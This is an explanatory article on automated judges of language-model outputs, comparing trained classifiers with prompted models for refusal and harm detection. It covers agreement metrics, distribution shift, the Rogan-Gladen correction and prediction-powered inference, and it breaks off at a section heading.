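# Trained Classifiers and Prompted Language Models as Judges of Model Outputs

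## How a trained classifier and a prompted model score an output

An automated judge is a program that labels or scores a language model's output. Researchers use these programs because models produce text much faster than people can read it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how 16 chatbots turn down harmful requests, using 3,200 responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sorted all the responses, and two of the researchers read 100 by hand to check its work.

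There are two main ways to build a judge. A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, whose weights have been fitted to labelled outputs, and it returns a label or a probability. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that follows scoring instructions in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. Both are compared against human labels, which are human raters' judgements of the same outputs. The model that produces the outputs is called the generator.

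Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a text message that looks as if it came from a bank and gets people to type in their password. The chatbot replies that criminals use such messages to empty accounts, then lists five signs that give them away. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of how models handle unsafe requests, counts a response as fulfilment only if it gives substantial content that directly helps with the request, and counts everything else as a refusal. By this definition the reply is a refusal because it doesn't give the user a message to send, even though it contains neither "sorry" nor "cannot" and its list resembles an answer.

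### The trained classifier

Training a classifier starts with labelled examples, and the labels depend on the rule used to assign them. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, labelled 1,706 ChatGPT responses by hand and found a continuum between refusal and compliance. They sorted the responses into eight kinds, dropped two rare ones and merged the other six into "complied" and "refused". In 21 responses, ChatGPT disavowed an answer and then gave it anyway. Reuter and Schulze labelled these as refusals, but the *SORRY-Bench* rule counts them as fulfilment. A classifier that learned one rule perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on such responses under the other.

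People also disagree when they apply the same rule. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators sorted responses into compliance, partial refusal and refusal. They agreed on 97% of the refusals but only 49% of the partial refusals.

The builders then train on one part of the labelled responses and keep the rest for testing, since a model with many millions of weights can memorise its training examples. *SORRY-Bench* has 7,040 human labels, 2,640 for training and 4,400 for testing. The split divides the responses to each request between the two sets, so all 440 basic requests appear in both. A good test score therefore shows that the judge works on new responses to familiar requests, but not whether it works on new requests.

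The classifier is typically an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, with a scoring layer on top. The best-known encoder comes from *BERT* (2018), whose smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million weights. It has already learned a good deal about language by filling in masked words in books and Wikipedia. The request and the response go in together, split into word pieces, with a special marker at the front. Each layer updates the numbers for every piece using the pieces on both sides of it. After the last layer, the 768 numbers at the marker's position represent the whole text.

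The scoring layer multiplies those 768 numbers by two sets of weights, one per label, which gives two raw scores, $z_R$ for "refused" and $z_C$ for "complied". That adds just 1,536 new weights. A softmax function turns the raw scores into a probability:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_R}}{e^{z_R} + e^{z_C}}$$

If the bank-message reply gets raw scores of 1.4 and −0.2, then $p$ is about 0.83. Training compares this with the human label $y$, which is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, by means of the cross-entropy loss:

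$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

The human label here is "refused", so the loss is $-\ln 0.83$, or 0.18. If the label were "complied", the loss would be 1.78, nearly ten times as large, because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly, including the encoder's, to lower the loss, and repeats this over the training set a few times. In *BERT*, three passes were enough for a standard set of language tasks.

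The label $y$ can be a fraction between 0 and 1. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a toxicity classifier on the fraction of annotators who called each comment toxic, which keeps some of the annotators' disagreement in the data.

Turning the probability into a verdict requires a threshold, often 0.5, above which the response counts as a refusal. A lower threshold catches more refusals but also raises more false alarms. Developers should choose the threshold on a third batch of labelled data, the development set, and leave the test set alone until the end.

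Reuter and Schulze got 96.5% accuracy from a BERT classifier of this kind. Labeling every response "complied" would have been right 62% of the time. A simpler model that only weighted words and short phrases reached 90.6%. The words "cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model" were among its strongest signs of refusal, and none of them appear in the reply about the bank message.

### The prompted judge

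With a prompted judge, the definition goes into the instructions. For the bank-message reply, the prompt would contain a definition of refusal, a rule for responses that lecture the user and then comply, the request, the response, and the required form of the verdict, such as a single final word, REFUSED or COMPLIED. Li and colleagues adapted their prompt from the codebook their human coders used. One of its rules is to read the whole response and judge it by what it does, regardless of what it seems to announce.

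The prompt may also contain a few labelled examples. According to *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023), such a few-shot prompt usually contains between 2 and 20 examples; a zero-shot prompt has none. Li and colleagues used 25 and made sure that none came from the 100 responses on which they tested the judge. The examples take the place of training data, but they affect the model only while it processes that prompt.

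Some prompts ask the model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Whether this helps depends on the task. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, twice each. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 6 of 20 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first. For judging refusals, *SORRY-Bench* found that reasoning slightly lowered GPT-4o's agreement with human labels, from 0.79 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Adding few-shot examples instead raised it to 0.80.

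Last, a program has to read the verdict out of the text. It usually searches for the agreed word, but this can fail. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 broke the required format in 1% to 4% of cases. In *SORRY-Bench*, some small models that were asked to judge whether a response was a refusal declined to judge at all when the prompt included an unsafe request.

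If the software exposes the model's word probabilities, an evaluator can use a neater method, as Mozes and colleagues did. The evaluator asks the model a yes-or-no question, looks up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, and rescales them to add up to 1. If "yes" has 0.60 and "no" has 0.15, the score is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. The prompted judge then gives a number between 0 and 1, as a classifier does, and it also needs a threshold.

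The big difference in practice is that changing the definition means editing a sentence for a prompted judge, but collecting new labels and retraining for a classifier. Either way, someone should check the new version on a validation sample, a set of human-labelled outputs set aside for measuring the judge's errors.

### Fine-tuned judges, and three kinds of question

A fine-tuned generative judge lies between a trained classifier and a prompted model. It is a language model trained further on judging examples, each with an instruction, a response and a verdict. It writes its verdict as text, as a prompted judge does, but its weights are trained in much the same way as a classifier's. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Vicuna twice on the same judging data, once to write verdicts and once with a scoring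 layer. On a test set labeled by GPT-4, the two versions reached 82.4% and 82.2% accuracy, and an encoder about a twentieth of Vicuna's size reached 81.3%. The ability to write therefore added almost no accuracy on this test, and Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier.

All these judges can score one output at a time, as they do for refusal, or compare two answers to the same question, as researchers often have them do for general quality. Comparisons bring out small differences, but the number of pairs grows fast, with 16 generators making 120 pairs. The order of the answers also matters. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two deliberately similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same only 65.0% of the time, or 77.5% with three worked examples in the prompt. Their remedy was to ask in both orders and record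 a tie if the verdicts differed.

A judge can also check an output against a reference answer, which suits questions with a right answer. In the maths test, GPT-4's wrong acceptances fell to 3 in 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand without seeing the candidates' answers.

### Measuring a judge on 200 responses

Suppose people have labelled 200 chatbot responses and a judge has scored the same 200. A confusion matrix counts each combination of labels (the figures are invented):

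| | Judge: refused | Judge: complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: refused | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Humans: complied | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The prevalence of refusal, its true share, is 80/200 or 40%. Accuracy is the share of responses on which judge and humans agree, (60 + 110)/200 = 85%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of real refusals that the judge flags, 60/80 = 75%. Specificity is the share of compliant responses that it passes, 110/120 = 92%. Precision looks at the flags alone and gives the share that are correct, 60/70 = 86%. F1 combines precision and sensitivity in their harmonic mean, which lies nearer the lower of the two:

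$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 60}{2 \times 60 + 10 + 20} = 0.80$$

Some agreement would come about by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts it. The humans say "refused" 40% of the time and the judge 35% of the time. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would say "refused" on 0.40 × 0.35 = 14% of responses and both would say "complied" on 0.60 × 0.65 = 39%. Chance agreement $p_e$ is therefore 53%. With observed agreement $p_o$ of 85%,

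$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.53}{1 - 0.53} = 0.68$$

So the judge covers about two thirds of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

Precision alone isn't enough to compare judges, because it doesn't count the refusals they miss. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, annotators labelled 200 responses from 32 models. A keyword search for phrases like "I'm sorry" had a precision of 93.0%, compared with 87.0% for the fine-tuned judge from *SORRY-Bench*. But the keyword search missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly the indirectly worded ones, while the fine-tuned judge missed 7. The fine-tuned judge's kappa was 0.80, about level with the 0.81 between the two human annotators. The keyword search's kappa, calculated from the published figures, was roughly 0.54.

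Accuracy can mislead as well. The judge in Li and colleagues also marked stylistic features of refusals. On two of these features, it matched the human labels 96.1% of the time, but kappa was 0.92 for offers of some other help and 0.55 for explanations placed before the refusal. The kappas differ because kappa depends on how common a feature is. On the basic question of whether the chatbot complied, the judge had an accuracy of 95% and a kappa of 0.86.

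### When the outputs change

All of these numbers describe a judge on one particular set of outputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the outputs on which someone built or validated a judge and the outputs it now has to score. Suppose the 200 responses came from a chatbot that mostly refuses with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", and its next version usually changes the subject instead. The new version still refuses 80 of 200 requests, but the judge catches only 40 of those refusals, down from 60. With the same 10 false alarms, the measured refusal rate drops from 35% to 25%, even though the true rate hasn't changed. This error can't be detected from the judge's output, only from new human labels.

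*SORRY-Bench* deliberately includes a shift of this sort. Half of its labelled responses are to rewritten versions of the requests. Some generators repeated a translated request instead of answering it. Encoded requests produced nonsense, and requests with persuasive padding sometimes produced a bulleted list that looked helpful but wasn't. A judge trained only on plain refusals and plain compliance could easily get these wrong. The definition can shift too, for instance when a company changes its policy on what its chatbot should decline.

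### From toxic comments to language models as judges

Early trained classifiers were built to score text written by people. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected human labels for over 100,000 Wikipedia comments and trained a classifier to detect personal attacks. It did as well as the combined judgments of three crowd-workers. The work grew into Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017.

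In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective API to measure how easily language models produce toxic text, with a threshold of 0.5. They also checked its judgments by hand, and agreed with it on 88% of 100 human-written texts and 80% of 100 texts from GPT-2. With samples that small, the gap could be chance, but it would fit with the classifier being less accurate on machine text. Welbl and colleagues (2021) wrote that such classifiers work outside their training domain when they score model output. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) likewise doubts that the scores mean much for generated text that differs in length, topic or style from the training comments.

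Researchers disagree about how to interpret a Perspective API score. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability of toxicity. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that Jigsaw scaled the score to a data set that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text. They also found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

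The shift to prompted judges came in 2023, and a study by Zheng and colleagues provided much of the evidence for it. Six models answered the 80 two-turn questions in the study's test set, MT-Bench. GPT-4 and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert in 85% of the cases where both picked a winner, while two experts agreed with each other in 81%. The claim that a language model judges as well as a person comes from this result.

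With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Excluding ties removes about a third of the votes used to compare GPT-4 with humans, presumably including many of the close calls, and raises the agreement expected from random guessing from 33% to 50%. Agreement also ranged from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% when one model was much stronger, so the overall figure, which was measured with the 2023 version of GPT-4, depends a good deal on which models were compared.

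Sending every output to a company's model raised concerns about privacy and reproducibility, so several groups trained open models as judges, including JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. According to Huang and colleagues, three of these four learned from verdicts by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and only Auto-J learned from human verdicts. The test labels for JudgeLM and Prometheus also came from GPT-4, so a high score on those tests shows that the judge agrees with GPT-4, but not necessarily with people.

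## What statistical theory says about judge errors and changed outputs

People measure a judge's error rates on one set of labelled outputs and then rely on those rates for other outputs. Whether they can do so depends on what differs between the two sets. Let $X$ be an output together with the request it answers, and $Y$ the label that people would give it. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of each combination, and it factors in two ways:

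$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

### Three kinds of shift

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, distinguish covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of outputs $P(X)$ changes but the labelling rule $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, as when the chatbot stopped apologising and began to change the subject. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) further divides $X$ into questions and responses, because either can change without the other, as when users ask the same model new questions or a new model answers the same questions.

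Under prior probability shift, the prevalence $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. For instance, refusals might become rarer while the remaining ones look just like the old ones. Under concept shift, the same output gets a different label. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), this can happen when the classes depend on a frame of reference, such as a company's refusal policy.

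To see what each shift does to a judge, it helps to write sensitivity as an average over the true positives:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \sum_x P(\text{judge flags } x)\,P(x \mid Y=1)$$

Specificity is the same kind of average over the true negatives. If only the prevalence changes, $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same, and so do both rates, for trained classifiers and prompted judges. If the outputs change, the averages are taken over different outputs and can rise or fall.

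A trained classifier can become less accurate when outputs change because its weights were fitted to the old wording. A prompted judge uses a written definition, so it may be more accurate on unanticipated wording, but no theorem guarantees this. The prompted judge's few-shot examples, threshold and measured error rates also come from old outputs.

A change in prevalence doesn't change sensitivity or specificity, but it makes a classifier's probabilities inaccurate. Suppose a classifier learned from data with 40% refusals and gives a response a refusal probability of 0.83, which is correct for that data. The response's text raised the odds of a refusal from 0.67 to 4.9, a factor of about 7.3. If only 5% of the new outputs are refusals, the same text raises the odds from 0.053 to 0.39, which is a probability of 0.28, but the classifier still returns 0.83. A prompted judge has no training prevalence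 of this kind, but if a developer chose its threshold on a development set, the best threshold changes for the same reason.

When the definition of a label changes, trained classifiers and prompted language models both keep applying the old definition until someone updates them, and human labels made under the old definition no longer reliably measure the accuracy of either.

Unlabelled outputs may not show which shift has happened. When the chatbot changed its style of refusing, the measured refusal rate fell from 35% to 25%, though the true rate stayed at 40%. A chatbot with a true refusal rate of 25% and the old style would have produced the same measured rate. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, data alone can't separate prior probability shift from covariate shift.

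The remedy depends on the kind of shift. González and colleagues simulated all these shifts and tested six methods for estimating prevalence under them. Methods that worked when prevalence changed didn't necessarily work under the other shifts, and none worked under every kind.

### A bound on the error after a shift

Ideally there would be a formula that takes a judge's old error rate and a pile of new, unlabelled outputs and returns a worst case for the new error rate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, came up with the best-known candidate. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

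$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $\epsilon_S$ is its error rate on the old outputs (the source), and $\epsilon_T$ is its error rate on the new ones (the target). The new error is at most the sum of the old error, a distance between the two sets of outputs, and the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both sets.

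The term $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is the largest change, between the old outputs and the new, in how often any two classifiers in the set under consideration, $\mathcal{H}$, disagree. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 2% of the old outputs and 40% of the new ones. The old labels provide little basis for choosing between them, but the choice affects 40% of the new verdicts, and the bound rises by at least 0.38. The last term, $\lambda$, covers a change in what the labels mean. It is large when the old and new labels follow different rules, because no single classifier then fits both.

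The bound is correct but rarely yields a usable number. Calculating $\lambda$ requires labels for the new outputs, and those labels would make the bound unnecessary. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that $\lambda$ makes the bound loose in many cases because it contains the errors from both domains. The distance is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers, which is infeasible to compute for a neural network, and searching only some of the pairs underestimates it.

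Then there is the sampling term, which with $m'$ unlabelled outputs from each side is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

The $d$ under this root is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Neural networks have very large VC dimensions. Even if the VC dimension were only the number of weights, which is 110 million in the smaller BERT, this term would exceed 200 with a million outputs from each side, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

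Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, checked how far later bounds had fixed this. They list 25 bounds, and none of the papers that presented them had calculated the whole bound. They then calculated four on image tasks chosen to be favourable, and all four were above 1. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the analysis. That still relied on covariate shift, which statistics can't verify, and on overlap, meaning that every kind of new output also occurs among the old ones. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) calls trustworthy and informative bounds for deep networks an open problem. With a prompted judge, it isn't even clear what $\mathcal{H}$ should be, because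 nobody picked the judge from a set of classifiers by fitting it to labels.

Ben-David and colleagues show that a simpler version of the distance can be estimated by training a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones. If that classifier errs on 5% of each set, the distance is at least 2 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. This is an easy way to detect changed outputs because it needs no human labels, but it can also flag harmless changes, such as a chatbot that now signs every reply.

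### How prevalence changes precision

A change in prevalence is the easiest shift to work through because the error rates stay fixed. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 outputs for harmful advice, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

| | 20% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 90 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
| Precision | 1,800 / 2,200 = 82% | 90 / 585 = 15% |
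| Flagged rate | 22% | 5.85% |

When only 1% of outputs are harmful, the judge has the same error rates as before, but there are so many harmless outputs that its false alarms far outnumber its correct flags. Judges that screen live traffic for rare misuse have this problem. Accuracy doesn't reveal it, because the judge's accuracy in the right-hand column is still 95%, and a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

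The flagged rate is also a poor estimate of the true rate, nearly six times too high in the 1% case. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain value and too low when it is above it. For this judge, that value is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10), or one third. The flagged rate also understates changes, rising by only 8.5 points when the true rate rises by 10.

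### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Since the distortion follows a formula, an evaluator who knows the error rates can undo it. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let $\pi$ be the true rate, $f$ the flagged rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. Flags come from true positives that the judge catches and true negatives that it gets wrong:

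$$f = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

Collecting the terms with $\pi$ gives $f = \pi(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$, and solving for $\pi$,

$$\pi = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the 1% case, this gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085/0.85 = 0.01, the true rate. The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a judge that does better than guessing.

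The weak point is that the evaluator has to estimate $Se$ and $Sp$ from human labels, and at low prevalence a small error in specificity causes a large relative error in the corrected rate. If the judge's specificity were really 0.94, it would flag 6.84% of outputs, and correcting with 0.95 would give an estimate of 2.2%, more than double the true rate.

Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that takes this into account. Its variance, for $n$ outputs scored by the judge and a validation sample of $m_1$ true positives and $m_0$ true negatives, is

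$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

With 100 labelled harmful outputs and 100 labelled harmless ones, the 1% estimate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, however many outputs the judge scores. Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the labels according to the judge's error rates. Here that means labelling about eleven harmless outputs for every harmful one, which reduces the margin to about 3.7 points. If people instead labelled 200 outputs drawn at random and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 1.4 points.

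The correction helps when the judge is accurate and the true rate is moderate. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.90 gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. A judge with both below about 0.854 never does. They also applied this analysis to seven prompted judges, using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers. None improved on human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to improve on them.

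The case for correcting the raw rate is stronger than this might suggest, because the usual alternative is to report it uncorrected. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and 200 human labels, the usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

### When a generator's style changes the error rates

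Everything so far assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same on the new outputs. Suppose they do for generator A but not for generator B. B gives harmful advice less often, but when it refuses, it explains at length how the scam works to warn people. The judge mistakes many of these warnings for instructions, which lowers its specificity on B to 0.88.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
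|---|---|---|
| True harmful rate | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Sensitivity, specificity | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Flagged rate | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Corrected with each generator's own | 10.0% | 8.0% |

The raw rates rank the safer generator last. Correcting them with the old error rates widens the false gap from 4.7 points to 5.6, because the formula divides by $J$ and so magnifies any error left in the numerator. The factor is only 1.2 for this judge, but it would be 3.3 with a $J$ of 0.3.

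This has happened with real models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as prompted judges to compare the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. A Rogan-Gladen correction with error rates shared between the two models widened Gemma 3's apparent deficit to 33.0 points. The 95% interval for that deficit, 19.4 to 49.3 points, excluded zero, so the wrong ranking looked statistically secure.

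The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, the latter barely better than guessing. Using separate judge error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, was too wide to be useful.

Fiedler therefore suggests reporting $J$ for each generator and the difference between them, $\Delta J$, with confidence intervals. These would have clearly revealed the problem in biology, but not in maths, where the interval for $\Delta J$ included zero under both judges. The two models were practically tied in maths, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 clearly behind, by 8.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge. When generators are close, an interval for $\Delta J$ that includes zero is therefore weak evidence that a shared correction is safe. Calculating $\Delta J$ also requires human labels for every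 generator, which cancels much of the labelling saved by sharing labels across generators.

Many studies still assume that a judge's error rates are constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, the latter based on three errors in 94 pairs. The study used these rates to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs, and it states that this assumes both rates are constant across the whole set.

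Judges that compare answers side by side have a similar problem. If a judge prefers long answers and the better models also write longer ones, the verdicts alone can't show how much of a win is due to quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) concludes that any split between style and quality based on verdicts alone is the analyst's assumption. It proposes either testing that assumption with a few trusted labels for each judge and task, or controlling how the items are presented so that the comparisons themselves separate style from quality.

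### Prediction-powered inference

If error rates don't travel well between generators, the alternative is to label a sample of the very outputs under study. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a small human-labelled sample with a large machine-labelled one. The judge $f$ scores $N$ outputs $\tilde X_i$, people and the judge both score $n$ others, and the gap between them on those $n$ corrects the big sample:

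$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j) - Y_j\big)$$

Suppose the judge flags 13.5% of 10,000 outputs from generator A. People label 500 more, drawn at random, and find 60 harmful ones (12.0%), while the judge flags 76 (15.2%). The judge's flag rate on this sample is 3.2 points too high, so the estimate is 13.5 − 3.2 = 10.3%. That is closer to the true 10% than the 12.0% from the human labels alone. The 500 outputs happened to include too many harmful ones, and the judge also flagged more of them than it did of the 10,000 (15.2% against 13.5%), which helped correct the estimate.

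This works without any assumption about the judge's error rates, but the labelled and unlabelled outputs have to come from the same distribution, and the judge has to be fixed independently of them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses the second condition, which is easy to break. An evaluator who rewrites a judge's prompt until it does well on the 500 labelled outputs can't then use those 500 for the correction.

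A poor judge can make the estimate noisier but won't bias it. The uncertainty depends mostly on the variance of $f - Y$, the gap between judge and human. For generator A this variance is 0.054, compared with 0.090 for the human labels, so the judge helps. For generator B it is 0.108, compared with 0.074, so an evaluator would do better to ignore the judge.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight $w$:

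$$\hat\theta_w = \bar Y + w\,(\bar f_{\text{large}} - \bar f_{\text{small}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average human label, and the two $\bar f$ are the shares of outputs the judge flagged in the large and small samples. A weight of 0 uses the human labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight for B is about 0.39, at which 500 human labels give the same precision as roughly 715 would alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan-Gladen correction when both apply. PPI++ was also the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, though on biology it estimated Gemma 3's lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8, and most of its intervals missed the true value.

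The two approaches fail under opposite conditions. Suppose prevalence is 20% in the human-labelled outputs and 1% in the new ones. On the labelled set the judge flagged 22%, 2 points too many. Subtracting 2 points from the new flagged rate of 5.85% gives 3.85%, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 1%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation and describe their method as unbiased under distribution shift, but their proof covers only shifts in prevalence with the judge's error rates held fixed, so it does not apply to generator B.

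| Method | Human labels needed | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flagged rate | None | False alarms and misses happen to cancel out |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | One labelled set, from any generator | Sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new outputs, and $J$ is well above 0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | A labelled set for each generator | The labelled positives and negatives are typical of that generator's, and $J$ is well above 0 |
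| Prediction-powered inference and PPI++ | A random sample of the outputs under study | The labelled and unlabelled outputs have the same distribution, and nobody tuned the judge on the labels |

### How many human labels a judge can save

All the dependable methods need human labels, and the reason for having a judge was to avoid them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much a judge can save at best. They consider yes-or-no scores, random sampling and any unbiased way of combining human labels with the judge's. With $\rho$ for the correlation between the two sets of scores, the judge can stretch a set of human labels by at most a factor of

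$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

PPI++ reaches this limit when the judge has scored enough outputs, so no cleverer unbiased formula can beat it.

The main theorem shows that if a judge's agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the generator's own score, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half and $\tau$ is at most 2. Suppose a generator answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 correct ones. Only half of its rejections are then right, and $\tau$ is 1.8. $\tau$ is this low because the judge's mistakes are as common as the failures it is meant to count.

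The theorem also applies to safety evaluations, where the score is the share of safe outputs. Generator B is safe 92% of the time, and the judge agrees with people on only 88% of its outputs, so the limit of 2 holds and the actual factor is 1.4. Generator A is safe 90% of the time, and the judge agrees with people on 94.5% of its outputs, so the limit does not apply and the factor is 2.3. In the 1% case, where the generator is safe 99% of the time, a judge with 95% accuracy gives a factor of only 1.15, so 1,000 human labels would be as informative as 1,150 without the judge. A judge therefore has to be more accurate to save human labels when the generator is safer.

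Agreement alone is a poor measure of the saving. If 2% of outputs are harmful and a judge flags 2% at random, it agrees with people 96% of the time and gets the overall rate right, but its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are harmful. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct rankings either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can misestimate a generator's score by up to 15 percentage points in either direction, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank only generators whose scores are more than 30 points apart. The minimum agreement needed therefore depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect.

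Rankings are most at risk when the judge is weaker than the models it ranks. If every model correctly answers all the yes-or-no questions that the judge does, plus some others, each additional correct answer contradicts the judge and counts as a mistake, so the best model comes last. Real cases are less extreme, but when Dorner and colleagues scored the ten leading models on MMLU, an older knowledge test, against the answers of Llama 3 70B, the order changed considerably, even though 79% of Llama's answers were correct.

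In their experiments on MMLU and on GPT-4's verdicts in MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often far below 2. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B but stayed below 2 for stronger models. These models are old now, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the generator, so it still applies when both improve.

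*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas that an evaluator can use, before collecting human labels, to calculate how many are needed to detect an effect of a given size. It warns that counting machine labels as human labels leads to samples that are too small.

The limit of 2 applies when judging is about as hard as the task itself, but checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the limit rises to 4. Dorner and colleagues also point to an exception for tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator. On those tasks, a trained classifier could save more human labels than a general-purpose model, provided that the new outputs resemble its training data.

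## Direct comparisons on the same labelled outputs

Several studies compare trained and prompted judges on the same outputs under conditions that favour the trained judges, with plenty of labels and outputs similar to those seen in training. But in most of these studies, the trained judge learned from a large prompted model's labels, so the results mainly show how well a small model can copy a large judge.

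### Checking answers against a reference

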